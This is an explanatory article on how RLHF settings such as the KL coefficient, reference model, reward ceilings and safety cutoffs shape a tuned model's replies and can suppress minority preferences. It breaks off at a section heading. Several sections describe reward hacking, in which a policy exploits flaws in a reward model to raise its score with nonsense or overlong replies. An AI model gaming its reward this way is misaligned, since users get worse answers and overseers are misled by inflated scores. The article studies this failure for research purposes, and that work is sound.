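# RLHF optimization settings as hidden value choices: KL penalties, reference models and reward thresholds

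## What are these settings, and where do they enter training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model so that its replies score well on a learned measure of what people prefer. Researchers developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to language models, at first mostly for summarizing text. OpenAI later extended it to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that people preferred the replies of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF then became the standard approach, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list GPT-4 and Claude among the models that use it.

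Much of what a model learns in RLHF comes from human judgements, but the developer also has to choose some settings, and four of them can change which replies the finished model gives. The *KL coefficient*, written β, determines how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, called the *reference model*. A *reward ceiling* slows or stops the growth of a reply's reward above a certain score. A *safety cutoff* is the score at which a reply counts as unsafe and earns its reward under a different rule.

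All four settings look like engineering details. To tell whether choosing them is also a value judgement, we have to follow the training process and see how each one affects the finished model.

### From raw text to a score

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens, or chunks of words. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it and repeats that step to produce a whole reply. The probability of the reply is the product of its token probabilities. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over replies to a prompt, and RLHF researchers call the model being trained the *policy* when they view it this way.

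The developer first pretrains the model to predict text from a broad collection of Internet data, which makes it a good imitator of what people write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why imitation isn't enough with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to carry information about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

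Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model on example replies written by people, which narrows the range of replies the model gives. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write these examples and used about 13,000 training prompts. The same contractors then ranked model-written replies, between four and nine at a time, on a further set of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

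These comparisons train the *reward model*, which gives each reply a single score, $r$. The link between scores and human choices is an old statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a person prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ equal to the logistic function of the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(a)-r(b))\big)}$$

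Equal scores mean an even split. A gap of 1 means $a$ wins about 73% of comparisons, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The reward gap is the log odds that a labeler picks $a$. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The reward model predicts choices only from the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift the scores so that the labelers' own example replies averaged zero.

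The single score also doesn't show whether labelers are individually unsure or divided among themselves. A gap of 1 could mean that every labeler wavers and picks $a$ 73% of the time, or that 73% of labelers always pick $a$ and 27% always pick $b$. The reward model assigns the same two numbers in both cases. Raheja and Pochhi cite a formal result that when labelers differ in type, pairwise comparisons alone do not reveal the mix of types. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned the taste of one particular group, chiefly the hired labelers and the company's own researchers, and not human values more broadly.

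*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a documentation page from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the same sequence of stages: training on example replies, training a preference model, and reinforcement learning against that model's scores. The four settings take effect in the last stage.

### What the optimization aims at

The developer starts the policy as a copy of the SFT model. The policy produces replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them without new human labels, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

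The reward model is only an estimate, though. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on some labelers' choices predicted other labelers' choices about 70% of the time. A reward model is even less reliable on text unlike anything labelers have ranked, and hard optimization tends to push the policy towards such text. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the policy's score rises but the policy doesn't get better by the standard the score was meant to measure. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists signs of a failed run, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers.

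The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt $x$, the developer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

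In practice, practitioners estimate the divergence by sampling replies from the policy, taking the ratio of each reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It isn't a true distance, though people often call it one, because swapping the two distributions changes its value. In the order written here, the penalty is large when the policy gives high probability to replies that are very unlikely under the reference model.

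What policy does this objective favour? One can solve for it exactly. Fix a prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reply's reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and rescaling so that everything sums to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

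Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Now substitute this into the objective. The reference terms cancel, leaving

$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues give essentially this argument. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) instead derives the optimum with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. It finds that the log probability of a reply at the optimum is its log probability under the reference model, plus $r(y)/\beta$, plus a constant.

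RLHF with a KL penalty trains the model to match the reference model's own distribution, tilted towards high scores, rather than to produce only the highest-scoring reply. β controls how steep the tilt is. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

The same point is easier to see in odds. Divide $\pi^*(a)$ by $\pi^*(b)$ and $Z$ drops out:

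$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, $a$ and $b$. Under the reference model, $a$ has a probability of 20% and $b$ has 80%, so the odds of $a$ over $b$ are 0.25. Reply $a$ scores higher by 1, which means labelers prefer it in about 73% of comparisons. At β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.72, to 0.68, and the probability of $a$ rises to about 40%. At β = 0.5, they grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.39, to 1.85, and the probability rises to about 65%.

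The tuned model usually gives reply $b$ at β = 1 and reply $a$ at β = 0.5, even though the labelers, the reward model and the reference model are the same in both cases.

At β = 1, the policy doesn't always give $a$, the better-scoring reply, because the penalty would exceed the reward. If $b$ scores 0 and $a$ scores 1, always giving $a$ earns a reward of 1, but the divergence from the reference model is $\log 5$, about 1.61, so the net result is −0.61. Leaving the reference model unchanged earns 0.20 with no penalty. Giving $a$ 40% of the time earns a reward of 0.40 with a penalty of 0.11, and the net result of about 0.30 is higher than both.

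The reference model matters as much as β in this calculation. If β stays at 1 but the reference model splits its replies evenly, $a$ ends at 73% instead of 40%.

A very large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged. As β approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the single best-scoring output, provided there is only one. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) works through this limit for image generators. Values of β in between give a family of targets. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the kind of KL penalty determines a family of optimal distributions and the coefficient selects one of them.

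Rewards and β enter the formula only as a ratio, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A published β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes rescaling the reward scores, partly to balance them properly with the KL penalty.

$\pi^*$ is also only a target, and real training runs may not reach it. By the derivation above, a policy falls short of the best possible objective by β times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for longer sequences of decisions. When β is small, a policy can come very close to the best objective value while its mix of replies remains some way from the ideal one. With β at 0.01, for instance, a shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence of 1, which is more than twice the divergence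 that separated the 65% policy from its reference model. The formula is therefore a guide to the direction and rough size of an effect, not a forecast of what a given model will do.

### Where each setting enters

The developer picks the reference model before optimization begins. It is most often the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage, according to Lambert, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The formula multiplies by the reference model's probabilities, so that model's tendencies carry over into the result.

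β enters at every step of the optimization. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the penalty token by token as the policy wrote. Some developers don't fix β directly. As Lambert recounts, the first team to apply RLHF to language models chose a target for the KL divergence, and a controller then raised β whenever the policy drifted too far and lowered it whenever the policy stayed too close. In that arrangement the developer's real decision is the target. Lambert also notes that most RLHF implementations still used the KL penalty as of 2026, while several recent recipes for models that use tools, among them those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out. Leaving it out is the same as setting β to zero.

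A reward ceiling adjusts the reward model's scores before they reach the optimizer. In the simplest version, the developer replaces each score $r$ with the smaller of $r$ and some cap. Other versions flatten the scores gradually. Both kinds change the gap $r(a)-r(b)$ in the odds formula. If both replies score above a hard cap, the gap becomes zero, and the odds between them are the same as under the reference model.

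A safety cutoff acts at the same point, but it determines which score is used as the reward. Meta's developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe replies or if the reply's safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

One popular method does without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the rearranged formula from the derivation above, in which a reply's reward equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ plus a term that cancels in any comparison, and substitutes it for the scores in the Bradley–Terry model. The developer then trains the policy directly on the labelers' choices by minimizing

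$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the reply that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one that the labeler rejected, so β and the reference model both sit inside the loss. A ceiling or a cutoff has no obvious place in this version, since there is no separate score to cap or to compare with a threshold.

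A reward ceiling is different from the clip threshold in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues and Meta's developers both used. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) explains that this threshold limits the size of each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. Meta's developers set it to 0.2. Roughly, once an update has made a token 20% more or less likely than it was just before, PPO gives no credit for pushing it further in the same direction. The old policy is the one from just before the update, not the reference model, so a long run of small updates can each stay within the threshold and still move the policy a long way.

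*Llama 2* gives the 0.15 cutoff, the 0.2 clip threshold and the values of β within a few lines of one another, beside the batch size. They do different jobs. Changing the cutoff, β or a reward ceiling changes $\pi^*$ itself. PPO's threshold appears nowhere in the formula for $\pi^*$, so it affects the route to the target and leaves the target where it was. (Since real runs stop short of the target, the route can still leave some mark on the finished model.)

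### When does a setting count as a value choice?

A setting is a *value choice* when the technical aims leave several options open and picking one over another would change how the model treats or represents people. Affecting people is too weak a standard by itself, because almost any change to training alters some reply to somebody.

*Llama 2* gives stable training and less reward hacking as reasons for the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues add that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the replies. Preserving variety is partly a technical aim, because a model that gives everyone the same reply is a worse product. But on a contested question, it also means keeping some people's answers in circulation, and the aim does not specify whose answers or how much of them.

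In some cases, it is clear whether a training decision is a value choice. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking replies for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Both sets of instructions were workable, and a model trained under one would treat some users' requests differently from a model trained under the other. Choosing between them is therefore a value choice, and it has nothing to do with β. By contrast, Lambert describes work on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal. His team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0 for reasons of stability and performance. It is hard to see whose opinions or interests a different β would have represented better.

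The test doesn't depend on anyone's intent. A developer who copies β from an earlier paper without thinking about it can still have made a value choice. The result also depends on how the setting is used. A β that is only an engineering choice for a terminal agent could be a value choice for a chatbot that answers political questions.

The two replies from earlier could be opposing answers to such a question, with labelers split 73 to 27. If training is stable and free of reward hacking at both β = 1 and β = 0.5, both values meet the technical aims, and the choice between them determines which side's answer most users will read. If reward hacking ruins the model at β = 0.5, only β = 1 is workable, and the model gives the minority's answer 60% of the time as a side effect rather than by anyone's choice.

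## What does the strength of the KL penalty decide?

The KL coefficient β is an exchange rate between the reward model's scores and the reference model's probabilities. Take two replies to the same prompt, and suppose the reference model gives $b$ much more often than $a$. By the odds formula, the optimal policy gives them equally often when

$$r(a)-r(b) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

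The right-hand side is the lead in score that $a$ needs to make up for being rare. Halving β halves that lead.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, response $a$'s lead in score over response $b$ is the log odds that a labeler picks $a$. If the scores are still on that scale, the optimal policy's odds of producing $a$ rather than $b$ are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labelers' odds raised to the power 1/β. A KL penalty of β = 1 leaves the labelers' odds unchanged, while β = 0.01 raises them to the 100th power.

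| β | Effect on the odds of a score lead of 0.1 (labelers split 52.5 to 47.5) | Labeler majority needed to lift a reply from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | × 2.7 | 61% |
| 0.05 | × 7.4 | 56% |
| 0.01 | × 22,000 | 51.1% |
| 0.005 | × 485 million | 50.6% |

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports the two smallest values of β, 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Taken at face value, these settings would let the slightest majority of labelers overrule almost anything the reference model had learned, but the models didn't behave that way, for several reasons.

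### Why a published β is hard to interpret

One reason is the scale of the rewards. Meta's developers "whitened" the scores before applying the penalty, which normally means shifting them to an average of zero and dividing by their standard deviation. A lead of 0.1 is then a tenth of a standard deviation, so it no longer corresponds to a 52.5% majority. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 2, the same lead would correspond to a majority of about 55%. Whitening makes it easier to reuse the same β with different reward models, but it also hides how large a majority the policy is responding to.

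Training also stopped far short of the optimum. At β = 0.005, a lead of one standard deviation would multiply the odds by $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits, and no real training run gets near that. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations on batches of 512, and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The table therefore shows the direction in which training pushed the models, but they moved only part of the way.

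Even a small β can have a noticeable effect, because divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply. If each of 300 tokens contributes 0.1, the total is 30. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.3, or about a third of a standard deviation of the whitened reward. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference model, so it matters little at the start of training and more later.

β also governed only part of the optimization. For the first four RLHF versions of the chat model, Meta's developers used rejection sampling, in which the largest model writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the developers fine-tune on the winners. They added PPO afterwards, on top of a model that rejection sampling had already moved towards high scores. Rejection sampling has no β in it. The number of replies per prompt and the number of rounds determine how hard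 it pushes.

Two runs with the same β and the same rewards can still differ in how strongly they hold the policy to the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how training code estimates the divergence and where it inserts the estimate. Subtracting the simple log-ratio estimate from the reward gives the intended penalty. Some code instead adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly. The gradient of that term averages to zero, so it exerts no steady pull towards the reference model, whatever the value of β. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics this way, training became unstable at β = 0.1 and at β = 1.

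Setting a target for the divergence, instead of fixing β, avoids some of these problems. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course gives the exact rule for the controller that adjusts β in the first RLHF work on language models. At each step, the controller computes how far the divergence is from its target as a percentage of the target, limits that figure to 20% either way, and changes β by a tenth of it, or at most 2%. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same divergence. A target also makes the scale of the rewards less important, because larger rewards push the policy away faster and the controller then raises β. But developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β or none at all. The open-instruct training code, for instance, now uses a fixed value of 0.05.

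### The engineering case for a penalty

Developers have a good reason to keep the policy close to its starting point: optimizing too far against a reward model can make the policy worse by the standard the reward model is meant to approximate. This reason is unrelated to whose opinions the model expresses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated the problem in an artificial setting, using a large reward model's "gold" scores in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized policies against the smaller ones. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the smaller model kept rising, while its gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

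"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plotted the gold score against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point and found that the curves with and without a KL penalty overlapped. A developer could have reached any point on the curve by training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment. The researchers warned that this finding was sensitive to other training settings and that they trusted it less than their other results. If it holds, how far the policy moves from its starting point matters most, and the penalty coefficient β is one of several ways to control that distance.

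Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model picked the better reply in about 70% of test pairs. To check whether the policy was improving, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its replies with those of the SFT model it had started from. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score the reward model gave but raised the share of comparisons that the policy won. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

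In the same experiments, a policy trained with β at 0.005 and unmodified rewards won only 0.4% of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions, after one pass through the training data. Its replies had become more than twice as long. When the scores were standardized by their running mean and standard deviation, the policy won about 0.1%. Meta's developers used the same β for their largest Llama 2 models, and standardizing puts the rewards on a similar scale to theirs. A β that worked for one developer can therefore ruin another's model, even after both have normalized their rewards. The model sizes, reward models, data and stopping rules all differed, so one can't say which of these prevented the same failure in Llama 2.

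A larger β doesn't always prevent reward hacking either. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare replies get hugely inflated scores. Suppose the reference model gives some nonsense reply once in a billion tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 100 points above everything else. Moving 1% of the policy's probability onto that reply raises the average reward by one point. The divergence rises by only about 0.15, so at β = 0.1 the penalty grows by only 0.015. Training would therefore still favor producing a lot of nonsense, and a developer would have to fix the reward model or limit its scores.

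### What remains open once hacking is under control

Developers have reason to avoid very small values of β, which invite reward hacking, and very large ones, which keep the model from learning much from the labelers. There may be a wide range in between where training is stable and the reward model is still reasonably reliable. Within that range, the developer's choice of β sets how much weight the labelers' preferences get when they conflict with the starting model's.

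A developer can sensibly choose β by trying several values and keeping the one that wins the most comparisons, but doing so already means deciding to give no credit for variety and to accept the judge's taste as the standard. A win rate is an average of verdicts on single replies. For any given prompt, the policy that maximizes it always gives the reply with the best chance of winning, even if that chance is only slightly better than the next reply's. The judge doesn't see that the model would have given everyone the same reply. The judge is often another model. In a separate human check on 200 examples, two of the researchers working with Fu agreed with each other 78% of the time and with their automated judge about 75% of the time.

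How much trust the labelers deserve depends on why they disagree. If a question has a right answer and each labeler is slightly more likely than not to find it, a small majority is evidence for that answer, and amplifying it can make the model more accurate. If the labelers just like different things, amplifying a small majority makes the model favor the majority's taste and serve people with the other taste less well. The policy receives only the gap in scores, which doesn't show why the labelers disagreed, so β amplifies it equally in both cases.

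Reward models are also least reliable when the gap between two replies is small. Meta's annotators rated how much better the preferred reply was. On pairs from Meta's helpfulness data rated "significantly better", the helpfulness reward model picked the preferred reply 80.7% of the time. When the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, its accuracy was 54.7%, not much better than chance. A very low β rewards the policy for acting on these doubtful differences. A developer could reasonably raise β for this reason alone, without any concern for fairness, and would still be deciding how much weight the starting model's tendencies get.

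No setting is neutral, even β = 1, which multiplies the reference model's odds by the labelers' odds on the Bradley–Terry scale without amplifying either. The result matches the labelers' split only if the reference model is evenly divided. If the reference model leans heavily one way, β = 1 preserves much of that lean, and the developer needs some reason to think it should be preserved.

### What a strong penalty costs in accuracy

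The clearest measurements of this trade-off come from recent experiments in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer in place of a reward model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks that each have many correct solutions, along with a checker that identifies which solution an answer uses. They measured success by pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, and diversity by the probability that two correct answers to the same prompt use different solutions.

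A model with half a billion parameters was trained at six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, with the untrained model as the reference. On PantryPlan, a planning task with ingredients and constraints, β = 0.3 worked well, with a diversity of 0.931 and a pass@8 of 0.825. On MathIR, a set of algebra problems, the same β gave a diversity of only 0.099 and a pass@8 of 0.207.

For comparison, d'Aliberti and colleagues used a method they call replay, which stores one example of every correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. Replay reached a pass@8 of 0.816 on MathIR, with even less diversity than the penalty gave. The gap between the penalty's 0.207 and replay's 0.816 therefore reflects the difference between the two methods, not the effect of having a penalty instead of none. Averaged over three of the tasks, though, raising β preserved more diversity and lowered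 the success rate.

The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why the two tasks came out differently. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then at β = 0.3 the optimal policy's odds of being correct are about 28 times the reference model's. If the reference model is right half the time, the success rate rises to about 97%. If it is right once in a thousand tries, the success rate rises only to 2.7%, which gives a pass@8 of about 0.20. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise that success rate to about 96%. These numbers are illustrative and don't prove that the MathIR result arose this way, but they show how a strong penalty can be harmless on a task the model already gets right about half the time and still severely limit performance on one it rarely gets right.

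Because all correct answers earn the same reward, the formula implies that the odds between any two of them at the optimum equal the reference model's odds, for every β above zero. The PantryPlan result is close to this, since the untrained model's diversity was 0.91. In theory, even a tiny penalty would therefore preserve the whole mix of correct solutions, but in practice it doesn't, because training reinforces whichever correct answers the model happens to produce. A solution with a small early lead is reinforced more often, which makes it still more common, and a weak penalty acts too slowly to reverse this. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove a version of this feedback loop for an idealized model, and show that the reward itself doesn't favor any single solution.

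Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, reached a similar conclusion by studying a much simpler problem. Their model has to find a path between two points in a network, and earns 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. They proved that, without a KL penalty, variety goes on declining in expectation even after the model has stopped making mistakes. With a penalty, any next step that the trained model still uses has a probability proportional to

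$$q_{\text{base}}(k)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(k)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $q_{\text{base}}(k)$ is the step's probability in the model before reinforcement learning, $p(k)$ is the chance that taking step $k$ leads to a valid path, and λ plays the role of β. A useful step that the original model rarely took stays in circulation, but it also can't become very common. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves variety and helps the model generalize when the original model is reasonably capable, and holds back learning when it is weak.

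A small experiment tested the theory on a one-layer transformer, which is far simpler than a real language model, using a network of 100 points. Without the penalty, the model reached perfect training accuracy but came to produce only one path for each pair of points, and its accuracy on new pairs eventually declined. With the penalty, it kept many paths but made more mistakes in training. Although the setup is very different from a chatbot, the result agrees with the much larger experiment that whether a given β is too strong depends on how good the reference model already is at the task.

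A developer who trains one model on many kinds of task therefore has reason to set β separately for each. Meta's developers varied β with model size, but used one value for all of a model's prompts, whether the reward came from the safety score or the helpfulness score. A single β applies the same trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference model to a request for safe medical advice and a request for a poem. Somebody has to judge whether that is appropriate, even though a single value may look more impartial than several.

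### Why many reasoning models dropped the penalty

Developers of reasoning models often want the policy to move far from where it started. A model that has rarely written long chains of mathematical reasoning can't learn to do so while a penalty keeps it close to its old behaviour. Three well-known training methods, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO) but remove its KL term. Their developers argued that staying too close to the reference model could limit reasoning. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), who describe these changes in *PrAg-PO*, also leave out the penalty and call this common practice.

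The main danger the penalty guards against, exploitation of the reward, is also smaller here, because a program that compares a final answer with the known solution is much harder to exploit than a reward model, which has only learned to predict what people like. Lambert makes this point and shows a training run on a 7-billion-parameter model with β set to zero. Over about a million attempts, the reward rose while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, which he considers a healthy pattern. Dropping the penalty also saves the computation needed to run the reference model on every reply.

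Setting β to zero removes the reference model from the objective, but the starting model still influences the result. Reinforcement learning trains on replies that the model itself produces, so it mostly strengthens things the model could already do. Lambert cites research finding that, among the many policies that solve a new task, this kind of training tends to settle on one close to the original.

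But when d'Aliberti and colleagues trained models of three sizes without a penalty, the variety of correct solutions generally fell. In the most extreme case, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. They also tested commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It got every answer right on a set of graph-colouring problems, but eight attempts at a problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings. We can't tell from tests of finished models how much of this came from a missing KL penalty and how much from the rest of their training.

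Regularization has since returned in another form, as developers train models to use tools over many steps. In large training systems, one copy of the model generates replies while another is trained on them, often with different software and at different speeds. The copy being trained can get ahead of the one generating replies, and updates based on out-of-date replies can wreck the training run. Lambert reports that in his team's work on terminal agents, instability grew once a task went past ten turns and didn't appear below five. Several recent methods deal with this by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. The methods for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 both do this, and neither has a KL penalty.

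These newer limits compare the policy with a very recent version of itself. Like PPO's clip threshold, they keep individual updates from going wrong, but they don't tend to preserve what the original model would have said. A developer can therefore regularize heavily while giving the reference model's answers no weight. Shah and colleagues found that the older penalty can steady training when the two copies differ greatly, so a developer might bring it back only for stability and, as a side effect, shift the balance between rewards and the starting model.

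### Zero penalty when the reward is human approval

The argument for dropping the KL penalty relies on two features of checkable tasks: the checker is hard to exploit, and every correct answer gets the same reward. Neither holds when the reward is a prediction of human approval.

Reward models can be fooled, and Fu and colleagues show how badly this can go under a weak penalty. In further runs on a well-known dataset of human preferences, they again trained several models on unmodified rewards. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate fell to zero, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also collapsed. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually without collapsing. So a weak penalty doesn't always cause collapse, but a developer can't count on avoiding it.

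How the reward treats ties matters even when nothing goes wrong. When a checker marks answers right or wrong, any mix of correct answers earns the maximum, so a policy trained without a penalty loses variety only through accidents of training. A reward model almost never gives two different replies exactly the same score, so with β at zero the optimal policy gives the top-scoring reply every time, however narrow its lead. On a mathematics problem, a user who sees only one valid proof still gets a correct answer. But on a question about abortion or how to raise children, the top-scoring reply is just the one the reward model predicts labelers will like best, and people who would have preferred another answer never see it.

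In a real run, the policy would stop well before that point. But without a penalty, nothing in the objective preserves the reference model's other answers, and how many survive depends largely on when the developer ends training. If the developer stops where the win rate is highest, that choice doesn't take variety into account either.

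## Does the KL penalty suppress minority preferences?

Researchers who blame the KL penalty for pushing minority views out of tuned models describe two different effects. In *majority sharpening*, which occurs when β is small, training turns a modest majority among labelers into near unanimity in the model's replies. In *reference bias*, the reference model's leanings carry over into the tuned model, even if the reward model is perfect. Either effect can lead to *preference collapse*, in which a reply that a minority prefers almost disappears from the model's output.

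Raising β weakens majority sharpening but strengthens reference bias, so a developer who confuses the two could adjust β in the wrong direction.

### Majority sharpening

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates how far a small β amplifies a majority's preference, using the rule that training raises the labelers' odds to the power 1/β. It reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

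Suppose labelers split 80 to 20 between two replies that the reference model gives equally often. At β = 0.1, the labelers' 4-to-1 odds become $4^{10}$ to 1 in the trained model, or about a million to one, so it gives the minority's reply about 0.0001% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues also imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage, and 20%, 15% and 10% choose three other answers. If the reference model gives all four answers equally often and β = 0.1, then by the same calculation the tuned model recommends a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time, so the other 45% of respondents would almost never see the answer they chose.

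They trace the problem to the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term, $H(\pi)$, is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more replies. The second term is larger when the policy's replies are likely under the reference model. β multiplies both, so a developer who lowers β to reduce the reference model's influence also reduces the reward for variety.

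The penalty does not cause the sharpening, since the optimum is even more extreme without it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the sharpening to the objective of maximizing expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting it. The formula supports this account, which implies that a small β does little to prevent sharpening.

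*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents "mode collapse", because the optimal policy gives some probability to every reply that the reference model can produce. That is correct, but the probability of a reply expressing a minority view could be 0.0001%, and a user who holds that view would then need about a million conversations to see it once.

### Reference bias

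Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, study a case with no sharpening. They set β to 1 and assume that the reward model captures the labelers' preferences exactly, so any mismatch between the optimal policy and those preferences comes from the reference model's bias.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of people who prefer apples to oranges 70 to 30 and a model that prefers them 90 to 10. At β = 1, a reference model that picks apples 79% of the time is enough to produce this mismatch. When the reference model is close to 99 to 1, the labelers have very little effect, and they introduced the term "preference collapse" for this situation.

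The KL penalty can also suppress a majority preference, because it favors answers that were already common in the reference model. If the reference model gives a reply 1% of the time and 60% of labelers prefer it, the tuned model gives it about 1.5% of the time at β = 1.

Other researchers sometimes misreport this result. The survey by Raheja and Pochhi credits Xiao and colleagues with a theorem that preference collapse follows from using *no* KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues do prove that a policy trained without the penalty gives only the top-scoring reply, but they call this almost trivial and use it to motivate the rest of their work. Their main claim is that collapse can happen even with the penalty, because of the reference model it uses.

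They also suggest that stopping training early reduces the bias to some extent. Whether this helps depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives the majority's reply too often, training raises that reply's share even higher, and stopping early limits the increase. If it gives the reply too rarely, stopping early leaves the share closer to the reference model's and further from the labelers'.

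### Why no single β matches the labelers

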